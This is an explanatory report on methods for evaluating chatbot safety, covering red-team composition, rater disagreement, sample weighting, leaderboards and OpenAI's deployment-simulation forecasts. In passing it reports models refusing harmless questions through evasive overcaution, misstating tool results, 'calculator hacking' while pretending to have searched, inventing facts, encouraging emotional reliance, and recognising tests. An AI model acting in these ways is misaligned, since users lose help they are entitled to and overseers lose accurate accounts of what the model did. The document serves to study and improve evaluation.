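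These interviews describe academic work better than industry practice, since only three of the 16 invited industry practitioners took part. The 15 interviewees in *Organization Matters* (2025) were more varied, and included company staff, outside contractors, product managers and a crisis management specialist. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), citing earlier research, reports that most employees who do this work have little training in languages, culture, law or ethics, and that most testing is in English.

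Different red teams can find very different things. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) used an algorithm to group conversations by topic and compared attacks from Anthropic's crowdworkers, attacks from an event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. The table gives each topic's share of each source's conversations.

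| Topic | Anthropic red team | DEF CON red team | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12.3% | 2.6% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 30.1% |
| Software and image analysis | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 13.5% |

The two red teams had different instructions and attacked different models, so their backgrounds explain only part of the contrast. The 0.4% also can't be used as the missing figure for the share of adversarial use, because an attacker who gets what she wanted has no reason to flag the conversation.

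In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of instructions by using the same automated attacker throughout. They wrote 45 versions of the instructions and collected 22,500 attacks on five models. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. From a success rate of 17%, close to the experiment's average, these factors would raise the rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Both effects are modest, but a developer comparing two models could easily mistake the effect of different instructions for a difference in safety.

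Red-teamers' life experiences also affect what they find. The participants in the study by Kim and colleagues had attended universities outside Seoul, which many South Koreans look down on. They used their experience of discrimination to find biased replies that an outsider might have overlooked. Some found the work stressful, and some came to think worse of their own group, though the work also gave participants a sense of agency. The researchers had turned away seven applicants with symptoms of trauma, to protect them. This was sensible, but it means that even a red team chosen for lived experience may lack the people discrimination has hurt most.

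*Reality Check* (2025) points out that members of the public can also find failures that specialists don't anticipate, such as failures in other languages or in uses the developer never intended. They don't need skill at attacking models to do this.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Counting successful attacks requires agreement on what is harmful. Four people rated a sample of the attacks in the study by Ganguli and colleagues, and their agreement scored 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Reducing the five-point rating to a yes or no raised the score to 0.49. Some ratings also required knowledge that the crowdworkers may have lacked, such as enough chemistry to tell whether instructions for making a drug would work.

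Social groups also disagree about how toxic or harmful AI outputs are. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany gave 27,375 ratings of model replies. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), groups differed in how harmful they found AI-generated images, and in how much their ratings changed when they considered harm to other people instead of to themselves.

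Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) inferred the rules that people appeared to follow when labelling content as safe or unsafe. Groups followed partly different rules, which helped predict where they would disagree, but the different rules often led to the same verdict. The study does not claim that belonging to a group causes someone to follow a rule.

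*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that a majority vote can erase the minority's view when groups disagree. Suppose that one group makes up a fifth of the raters, and that 80% of its members find a reply harmful, compared with 10% of everyone else. A randomly chosen rater then has a 24% chance of calling the reply harmful, but a majority of three randomly chosen raters will do so only about 15% of the time.

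Weidinger and colleagues had members of the targeted group judge attacks on that group, and medical professionals judge medical replies. When two raters differed widely, a third read their reasons and added another rating, and the researchers kept all three. They report that matching raters to the targeted group made the ratings more sensitive to harm. Evaluators who use this method should also report how often raters disagreed, since an attack success rate of 10% is less certain if raters disputed half of the successes.

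### Too many attackers in safety tests

Attackers are rare in most tester pools, but safety tests can focus mostly on them, as OpenAI's did before the GPT-4o update. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those tests mainly to track progress. A model could therefore mislead an ordinary user and still pass every test that could block its release.

OpenAI has since added the tests it promised on emotional reliance and mental health. According to OpenAI's addendum to the system card for GPT-5, a document about the model's safety, these tests check whether the model produces content that the company's policies forbid, so a cold or useless reply to someone in distress would presumably pass.

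*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) shows how a test can miss harm to vulnerable people who have no bad intentions. The researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money, and had another language model rate the answers for safety from 1 to 7. Without any information about the user, this model rated the answers at about 5, or "safe". When told that the user was, for example, poor, isolated and chronically ill, it rated the same answers at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". In a second experiment, adding up to five facts about the user to the question didn't fully close the gap, even when professionals had chosen the facts most relevant to safety.

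The size of the drop is uncertain, because the judge's ratings weren't checked against a large set of human ones, and a judge that reads about a user's troubles may just become more cautious. But the underlying problem is real, since advice to save money by skipping meals might do little harm to a healthy student and serious harm to someone with diabetes. Testing with adversarial users would not reveal that difference.

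Giving adversarial users too much weight in an evaluation can also make a model worse for everyone else. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, the models that were hardest to attack tended to avoid harm by being evasive. Suppose that 80% of a test suite is adversarial. Model A fails in 10% of adversarial conversations and 1% of ordinary ones. Model B refuses more often, so it fails in 5% of adversarial conversations, but it also refuses harmless questions and fails in 6% of ordinary ones. On this suite, A has a failure rate of 8.2% and B has a rate of 5.2%, so B looks safer. If only 1% of real conversations are adversarial, A's overall failure rate is about 1.1% and B's is about 6%.

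### A separate test or one average

Weighting the suite to match real use would correct this ranking, but resistance to attack would then barely affect the score. The evaluator could compensate by giving more weight to severe failures. A single score weighted this way is useful because a developer deciding whether to release a model has to weigh attackers against other users, and explicit weights show how it made that tradeoff.

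But the result then depends almost entirely on the weight given to severity. In the earlier example, the model failed in 2% of ordinary conversations and 30% of adversarial ones, and one conversation in a thousand was adversarial. If all failures count equally, attacks contribute about 1.5% of the total. If a successful attack counts as much as 10,000 ordinary failures, attacks contribute more than 99%, and the developer could double the ordinary failure rate and barely change the score. People could reasonably defend either weight.

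A separate adversarial test is better than a representative sample for assessing severe harms that a single successful attack could cause. It should estimate the chance that a given kind of attacker reaches a given goal with a given amount of effort. For example, a developer might report that three of ten specialists reached the goal within 40 hours. Feffer and colleagues argue that success rates from exercises with different instructions aren't comparable, so the developer should also publish the instructions, or at least describe them. Feffer and colleagues also argue that a red team can't rule out harms it wasn't asked to look for.

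The number of attempts real attackers will make is as uncertain as their share of conversations. Evaluators can therefore report the chance of success after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts instead of choosing one number. These chances are best measured directly where possible, because attempts may not be independent.

Some adversarial use belongs in the average. When a bored teenager gets a chatbot to swear, the harm is small and doesn't lead to anything worse, so it is enough to measure how often this happens. For severe harms, the developer should set separate limits for attacks and for ordinary use before it sees the results. Otherwise it may be tempted to use good results against attackers to excuse failures with distressed users.

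## Choosing, sizing and weighting a sample of testers

A developer may want to know how often its model fails overall, which users it serves worst, or whether it fails in ways nobody has noticed. To estimate the overall failure rate, the developer should draw most test conversations from the most common kinds of use, because those contribute most to the total. To compare groups of users, it needs enough conversations from each group, including the rare ones. To discover new failures, it needs people and situations that differ from one another as much as possible, but it doesn't need weights, since a single failure is enough reason to investigate.

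Most developers want all three answers from one budget, so they have to decide which matters most before they recruit anyone.

### The unit and the strata

Whether to sample conversations or people should depend on the question. Suppose a model fails in 4% of conversations, and a typical user has 30 conversations a month. If failures occur at random, about 71% of users will experience at least one failure in a month (1 − 0.96³⁰). The share is lower if failures are concentrated among a few users. A sample of single conversations can't show how concentrated they are, so a developer that wants a rate per person has to follow people for the whole month.

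The developer should stratify by kind of use. To settle overlaps, it could first pick out adversarial and relational conversations by purpose, then split the rest by effort. A five-word question about a breakup would then count as relational, and a five-second birthday verse as casual.

The same rule has to apply to the test conversations and to the data on real use that supply the shares. Suppose relational conversations make up 5% of real use, but the classifier that measured the shares labelled half of them as casual. In the earlier example with four kinds of use, this would lower the estimated overall failure rate only from 3.96% to 3.86%. But it would halve the estimated number of relational failures, and the developer might decide they weren't worth fixing.

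### HUMAINE

Most large panels use demographic strata instead. HUMAINE, a public ranking of chatbots, is based on such a panel, and *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the ranking in detail. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells access to them, so they have an interest in showing that recruited panels are better than volunteers.

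The study recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and paid them £9 an hour. The sample was balanced across 22 overlapping groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, the participant picked the better model or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities, such as communication style. The study compared 28 models and collected 119,890 judgments.

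Sending the same messages to both models makes the comparison fairer but the conversation unnatural. If one model asks how old the user is and the other answers straight away, the user's next message has to suit both. A model that asks good questions may therefore get less credit than it would in an ordinary conversation.

To turn the judgments into a ranking, the researchers estimated a general skill θ for each model, plus an adjustment u for the rater's age, ethnicity and political group. The advantage of model i over model j for a particular rater is

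η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (u_i − u_j) / √3

where each u is the sum of the three adjustments, and dividing by √3 keeps their combined effect on the same scale as a single one. The chances of each outcome are then

P(i wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(j wins) = e^(−η) / Z

with Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν. The number ν determines how common ties are. When participants chose an overall winner, about 10% of comparisons were ties, which corresponds to a ν of about 0.22 for evenly matched models. An advantage of η = 0.2 then means 54% wins and 36% losses. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, so ν would be about 3.7, and the same advantage would mean only 21% wins and 14% losses. Ordinary conversations seldom give people a reason to prefer one model's safety over another's, and Petrova and colleagues recommend specialised scenarios for that purpose.

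Finally, the researchers used *post-stratification*, weighting results after collection so that group shares match known population shares. They averaged each model's adjustments using census shares and added the result to its general skill. This treats the effects of age, ethnicity and politics as separate, although the researchers found signs that they interact. In Britain, the particular combination of ethnicity and politics explained half of the variation in tie rates between groups defined by both. But some of those groups were tiny, with only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK.

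Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Newer models have since made that ranking out of date, but the differences between groups are still informative. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many of the lower-ranked models had almost equal scores, so chance would move some of them a few places. But the 22 groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons, so chance can't easily explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity or politics.

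A developer that tests only on young adults could therefore choose a model that older people like less. HUMAINE is much less informative about different kinds of use. A language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as information-seeking, 10.5% as personal advice and 2.4% as technical assistance. The median conversation had six turns, and Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that such short exchanges can't capture what happens over a long relationship with a chatbot.

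The quality checks also discouraged casual and adversarial use. Another language model warned participants who sent single-word messages, which are typical of casual use, or tried to manipulate the system, which is typical of adversarial use. It also warned those who suddenly changed topic. Fewer than 1.6% of participants were removed for reaching three warnings, but that figure leaves out anyone who wrote more carefully after a first warning. The checks therefore protected the ranking from careless participants by making everyone behave more like a careful tester.

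### Opt-in leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, doesn't recruit its testers. Visitors to the website put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. This collects a huge number of votes at little cost, on questions the visitors chose themselves, which makes it useful for discovering problems. But few people compare chatbots for fun, and census weights can't make those who do resemble people who would never visit such a site.

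Companies could also influence the ranking by choosing which results to publish. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Arena let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Submitting several versions also helped in experiments on the real site, even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

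Identical versions of a model get different scores by chance, and the best of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. Publishing only the best score therefore biases the result upward. A developer could make the same mistake in private by testing a model on several panels and reporting only the result from the panel that liked it most.

Large numbers of votes also don't guarantee a stable winner. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the top model on Chatbot Arena by removing two of 57,477 votes. In both votes, the leading model had lost to one ranked far below it. The top two models must have been nearly tied, and the researchers looked for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. MT-bench, which uses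 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, was more stable, and changing its winner required removing 92 of 3,355 judgments.

### Who counts as the public

In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) asks whether an evaluation should represent the experience of a model's users, people who agree to take part in studies, or anyone who wants to report a problem.

Records of real use show what people do when nobody has set them a task, but not why they did it or what happened afterwards. Researchers can ask study participants about both, but the conversations are less natural. Dai also wonders who takes part in such studies. Academic studies on Prolific typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and people at the workshop couldn't work out how this affects the sample. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour, which raises the same doubt, because census weights correct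 for age but not for willingness to chat for that wage.

Evaluators can avoid recruiting testers by collecting reports from the public. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose that anyone who interacts with a released system should be able to report a suspected problem, and that evaluators should combine these reports over time. This could reveal failures that developers didn't think to test for. But like other complaints, the reports can't show how often the system fails.

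Any of these groups can leave out people who don't use the model but are affected by its use. When the man in the divorce sends his wife the message that a chatbot encouraged, she bears much of the harm but isn't in any sample of users. Dai mentions polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. An evaluation of usage can leave out non-users without making a statistical error, but the developer shouldn't present its results as the public's opinion.

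### Following relational users for weeks

An evaluator can ask any tester to request a recipe, but an attachment to a chatbot takes time to form. To study relational use, the evaluator has to recruit people who already confide in a chatbot, or follow new users until some begin to.

Someone who has talked to the same Replika character for a year probably won't treat an unfamiliar test model as an old friend, so it is better to study them in their own account, with their permission. New users give a cleaner baseline, but many will leave before a relationship forms.

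Dropout from a study can hide harm, just as users leaving a product can. If the model harms 10% of participants, and they drop out at 20% a week while the others drop out at 10%, a survey of those who finish eight weeks would put the harmed share at about 4%. The evaluator should include everyone who started the study in the denominator, and send one short question to anyone who drops out, asking why. It should pay people for staying in the study, not for each message, because paying per message would encourage the heavy use that the study is meant to observe.

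People also withhold the conversations that matter most. A participant may let a program count how often the model discouraged her from seeing friends, but not let a researcher read what she said about them. Automatic grading inside the participant's own account would help, although the evaluator would need full transcripts from some volunteers to check the grader.

### Testing people in distress

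People in a crisis are the most important relational users to protect and the hardest to test. They may not be able to weigh the risks of taking part, and a payment may sway someone who badly needs money. If a participant tells the model that she plans to hurt herself, someone has to step in, and after that the conversation no longer shows what the model would have done alone. The evaluator can count any harmful reply that came before the intervention, but a live test will miss failures that would have come later.

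Excluding everyone at risk from testing protects the participants but not the model's future users. Distressed people will then first use the model after its release, or in an A/B test like the one OpenAI ran on GPT-4o, where no clinician has to be on call. So there is a case for including some of them earlier, under better conditions, such as with a clinician on call.

A cautious evaluator would start with simulated users and with clinicians playing patients, and fix any problems these tests reveal. The evaluator could then invite people who have recovered from a crisis to donate old conversations, which doesn't expose them to new replies but leaves out people who didn't recover. Live tests with vulnerable people would come last, with a clinician watching and a stopping rule written in advance. Nobody should have to use a model that the evaluator expects to be worse for them than the one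 they use now.

### Dividing the sample between the strata

Suppose the developer can afford 4,000 test conversations, has independent graders so that repaired failures still count, and uses the shares and failure rates of the earlier four-kind example. The adversarial stratum covers only everyday mischief here, since severe attacks need the separate test described before. With n_s conversations in stratum s, the variance of the weighted overall rate is

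Σ W_s² σ_s² / n_s, where σ_s = √(r_s (1 − r_s))

This is smallest when each n_s is proportional to W_s σ_s. Large strata get more conversations because they contribute more to the total, and strata with variable outcomes get more because their rates are harder to estimate precisely. In the example, σ_s is 0.196 for casual use, 0.14 for tool-oriented, 0.271 for relational and 0.433 for adversarial. The best division for estimating the overall rate is therefore about 63%, 25%, 7% and 5%, in the same order.

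The table compares this with an equal division and a compromise. The figures in brackets are 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Kind of use | Best for the overall rate | Equal | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 2,529 (±0.8) | 1,000 (±1.2) | 1,600 (±1.0) |
| Tool-oriented | 993 (±0.9) | 1,000 (±0.9) | 1,000 (±0.9) |
| Relational | 292 (±3.1) | 1,000 (±1.7) | 800 (±1.9) |
| Adversarial | 186 (±6.2) | 1,000 (±2.7) | 600 (±3.5) |
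| **Overall rate** | **±0.58** | **±0.79** | **±0.65** |

Dividing the sample to get the most precise overall rate leaves too few conversations in the small groups. With 292 relational conversations, a true failure rate of 8% could easily be measured as 5% or 11%. Dividing the sample equally among the groups fixes this but makes the overall rate less precise.

The *design effect* is the factor by which a sampling design increases the variance compared with a simple random sample of the same size. If outcomes vary equally in every stratum, the design effect of dividing a sample equally among four strata is 4 × Σ W_s², or 4 × (0.36 + 0.1089 + 0.0025 + 0.0004) ≈ 1.89 here. The 4,000 conversations would then give the same precision as about 2,120 randomly sampled ones, which is their *effective sample size*. Using the actual failure rates lowers the design effect to about 1.71, because the two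 largest strata have the least variable outcomes.

The compromise seems the best choice for most developers. It widens the overall margin by less than a tenth of a point and narrows the relational margin from 3.1 points to 1.9. But it still includes too few relational conversations to reliably detect a modest improvement in a new version. The developer would need about 2,550 with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the relational failure rate from 8% to 6%.

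The developer doesn't know σ_s before the test. It can estimate it from an earlier model's failure rates or from a small pilot, but a pilot uses part of the budget and may give unreliable estimates. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such choices on collections of model outputs that people had already judged in full. Unequal allocation reduced the error in some collections. In others it increased the error, because an automatic judge was confident about answers on which human verdicts varied, so the procedure sent too few of those answers to people. The paper recommends proportional sampling as a starting point. That suits an overall average, but a developer that cares about relational users still needs a minimum number of testers from that stratum.

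### Ruling out a rare failure

Some failures are serious enough that the developer wants to show they almost never happen. As with repeated attacks, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n, where p is now the true failure rate. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

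If a test of 100 relational conversations finds no failures, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the developer needs 3,000 relational conversations without a failure. If it drew conversations at random and 1.9% of them were relational, as in the ChatGPT study, it would need about 158,000 to get 3,000 relational ones. It would need far fewer if it recruited relational users directly.

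A good model can fail this test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a failure. At 0.01%, it has a 74% chance. One failure doesn't prove that the model is over the limit, but it raises the upper bound to about 4.7 / n, so the developer would need about 4,750 conversations with no more than one failure to rule out a rate of 0.1%. The developer should choose the larger test in advance, because adding conversations until the result looks good makes the bound invalid.

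The same formula can be solved for the sample size needed to find a failure of a given frequency. The developer needs about 1,500 relational conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one of every 500.

### Several conversations from each tester

All these sample sizes assume that conversations are independent, which they are not if each tester supplies several. Someone who writes vague questions will write many of them, and someone who asks for sources will keep asking. If each tester supplies m conversations, the variance grows by a factor of about

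1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between outcomes in two conversations from the same tester. (This is a different ρ from the one in Meng's formula.) If ρ is 0.1 and 300 testers have ten conversations each, the factor is 1.9, so the 3,000 conversations are worth about 1,580 independent ones. A clean result would then give an upper bound of roughly 0.19% instead of 0.1%. If 30 testers had 100 conversations each, the factor would be 10.9 and the bound about 1.1%.

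Collecting more conversations from the same testers soon adds little. The effective sample size for 30 testers can't exceed 30 / ρ, which is 300 when ρ is 0.1, however many conversations they have. The money is usually better spent on new testers. Relational use is an exception because some of its failures appear only after weeks with the same person. An evaluator studying it has to accept many conversations per tester and judge the sample size by the number of testers.

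A developer also can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every tester has the same result. The developer has to take a value from a similar test in which some conversations failed, or report the bound for several values of ρ.

### How many people should judge each conversation

Raters disagree about what counts as a failure, so the developer also has to decide how many should judge each conversation. With 1,000 judgments, it could have one person judge each of 1,000 conversations, or ten people judge each of 100. The variance of the estimated failure rate is

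B / N + V / (N × K)

where N is the number of conversations and K the number of raters for each. B is the variance between conversations in the share of raters who would call them failures, and V is the average variance between raters of the same conversation. When the total N × K is fixed, only the first term changes, and it is smallest when N is as large as possible. If the failure rate is 4% and half of the total variance lies between conversations, one rater per conversation gives a margin of ±1.2 points and ten raters give ±2.8.

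*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable when studies collected one rating for each of n documents than when they collected two ratings for each of n/2 documents.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) appears to give the opposite advice, finding that more than ten raters per item are often best. The researchers simulated two models that label items such as social media comments or chatbot conversations. One labelled exactly as a crowd of people would, and the other made extra errors. They then measured how many human judgments it took to tell the two apart reliably. One or two raters per item were usually enough when only the majority verdict counted, but many raters worked better when the models had to match the full spread of human opinion. On one set of chatbot conversations, the majority-vote comparison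 needed 1,000 judgments with one rater per conversation, while the comparison of full opinions needed 500, with 80 raters per conversation.

At 80 judgments per conversation, 500 judgments cover only about six conversations. Six may be enough to distinguish two simulated labelling models, but they can't represent casual, tool-oriented and relational use. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends more items for measuring majority verdicts and more raters for measuring the range of opinion. A developer that wants to estimate a failure rate should therefore use many conversations with few raters each, and give a small random subset of them to ten or more people to see how much they disagree.

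The number of different raters also matters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the same people judging many items. For a set of online comments that people had rated in batches of 20, this raised the number of judgments needed for the majority-vote comparison from 500 to 2,500. The clustering problem is the same as with testers, because one strict rater who judges 500 conversations can shift the whole result.

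A high cost of collecting conversations can justify more raters for each one. If a conversation costs c₁ to collect and each judgment costs c₂, the best number of raters per conversation is √((c₁ / c₂) × (V / B)). If B equals V and each judgment costs £1, a relational conversation that costs £20 to collect should have four or five raters, and a casual one that costs £1 to collect should have one.

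Automatic judges can reduce the amount of judging people have to do. Liu and colleagues sorted responses into ten groups by automatic score, had people judge a proportional sample from each group, and weighted the human averages by group size. Correcting the result further with the automatic scores reduced the mean squared error by only about 1% to 5%. Skipping this correction also keeps the automatic scores out of the final figure, since the method then uses them only to choose which responses people read.

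### Weighting and reporting the results

With the compromise division, the developer would expect 64 failures in casual use, 20 in tool-oriented, 64 in relational and 150 in adversarial. The total is 298 failures in 4,000 conversations, or 7.5%, nearly twice the true overall rate, because the sample deliberately over-represents relational and adversarial conversations. Weighting casual conversations by 1.5, tool-oriented by 1.32, relational by 0.25 and adversarial by about 0.13 brings the estimate back to 3.96%.

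The margins have to allow for clustering. If each tester supplied ten conversations and ρ is 0.1, every margin grows by a factor of √1.9, or about 1.4, so the overall margin becomes ±0.9 points and the relational one ±2.6 points.

The report should give each stratum's failure rate, margin of error, number of people and number of conversations alongside the total, as well as the shares used to calculate the weights. It should also describe how the developer found the testers, which ones it removed and how many dropped out.

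Readers can then apply the results to their own users. Suppose a company plans to give the model to its staff and expects 20% of their conversations to be casual, 78% tool-oriented, 1% relational and 1% adversarial. If the failure rate in each stratum stayed the same, the company's overall rate would be 0.20 × 4% + 0.78 × 2% + 0.01 × 8% + 0.01 × 25%, or about 2.7%. The company couldn't have calculated this if the developer had published only the overall rate of 3.96%.

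## Replayed conversations and simulated users as substitutes for testers

A developer with a model already in use can test the next one without recruiting anybody. Its users have written millions of messages for their own reasons, and the developer can give those messages to the new model and grade the replies. Anyone without such records can have a language model play the user instead. Both methods cost far less per conversation than paying people, so an evaluator can afford the hundreds of thousands of conversations needed to measure a rare failure.

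### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried the first method on OpenAI's own releases. They call it *deployment simulation*, which means replaying real conversations up to a user's message and letting an unreleased model write the next reply. The conversations come from *production traffic*, the real conversations that users have with a released model. The procedure has five steps:

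1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, checks each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast for that category.
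5. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates with the forecasts.

For example, a user asks GPT-5.2 about a mole, gets an answer, and then asks whether it can wait until after her holiday. GPT-5.4 receives both questions and the old answer and writes its own reply to the second question. OpenAI samples messages rather than conversations, so long conversations contribute more messages to the sample, and all the rates are shares of replies.

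Replayed messages are as short and vague as when users wrote them, and the users weren't writing to earn a fee or to be good testers. Tester pools tend to lose both qualities. The new model is also less likely to identify a replayed conversation as a test. When the researchers asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

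### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered the versions of four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, that reason before answering. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, help with violence, invented facts, false claims about tools, and encouragement of emotional reliance. The categories did not include everyday flattery or ordinary mistakes, such as bad medical advice given without deception.

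The researchers first tested whether the replays could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common with the new model. They compared the replays with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a standard test made up of real messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. This comparison was possible only for nine categories of forbidden content. Across all 20 categories, the replays correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

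The replays do seem more accurate than the difficult prompts, but by less than the 92% and 54% suggest. Those percentages are 12 and 7 cases out of 13. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change and the researchers counted it as wrong. That is a fair way to score a test that can't detect a change, but without those three cases, the replays were right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. With the small changes included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

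Predicting the size of a rate is harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
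| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The forecast for emotional reliance predicted a slight fall, but the rate rose to two and a half times its earlier level, so that forecast would have misled anyone worried about relational users.

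### The comparison with assuming no change

A developer could also forecast by assuming that each rate will stay as it was with the previous model. Williams and colleagues had preregistered a test of whether the replays would beat this assumption, which means that they published the method before seeing the results. If k is the observed share of replies with a misbehaviour and p is the forecast, the forecast's penalty is

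−[k log p + (1 − k) log(1 − p)]

The penalty is smallest when p equals k. The researchers averaged the penalty over the 20 categories and found that the replays did not beat the assumption of no change (the p-value was 0.66, and success required a value below 0.05).

Two common misbehaviours largely decided this result, because the same relative error adds more to the penalty in a common category than in a rare one. In units of 0.0001, the replays' total penalty was 6.5 higher than the no-change forecast's. Invented facts added 10.0 to this difference, and tool results subtracted 9.7. The replays would have had the lower penalty if invented facts had been left out, so one release is too little to settle which forecast is better.

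The replays were closer to the truth in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. A developer can't use this result to choose when to rely on replays, because they don't know beforehand which rates will change that much. Replays are probably most useful as a warning that something may have changed.

OpenAI also made its final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release. It registered a first set on March 6, 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered new forecasts on April 20, before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The March forecasts hadn't beaten the no-change assumption either. The April forecasts did beat the estimates based on difficult prompts on the same kind of penalty (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found an error in those estimates. Correcting it improved them and weakened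 the result to p = 0.047, which the researchers don't call confirmatory. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and 54% but not the failed comparison.

Agreement between forecast and outcome doesn't show that the graders were right. If a grader overlooks half of all cases before the release and half of them afterwards, the forecast will look perfect even though both rates are too low.

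### Calculator hacking and simulated tools

The largest prediction error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay real users' conversations with the same model. Because the model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, such as the software that runs the model and its tools. Differences in the environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the environment had matched real use exactly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the software they used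 to generate replies, which differed from the software that serves real users. They say they have since fixed the problem, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit in step 3 works. The misbehaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later audited a simulated release of that model. This evidence is limited to one success, on a fairly common misbehaviour that the researchers already knew had occurred.

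Tools are a bigger problem for agents. A coding agent may open files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one session, and a developer can't let an untested model repeat those actions on live systems. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the log of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. They then had another model compare a real continuation with a simulated one and pick the real one. This judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

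This result comes from about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. They are invested users, and how they work with an agent may be a poor guide to how a novice who approves every action does.

### Who is missing from the replays

The ChatGPT replays include only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They exclude conversations with attached files and temporary chats, which users choose when they don't want a conversation kept in their history. They also exclude OpenAI's staff, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, and all API traffic. Williams and colleagues say their estimates best represent this filtered traffic.

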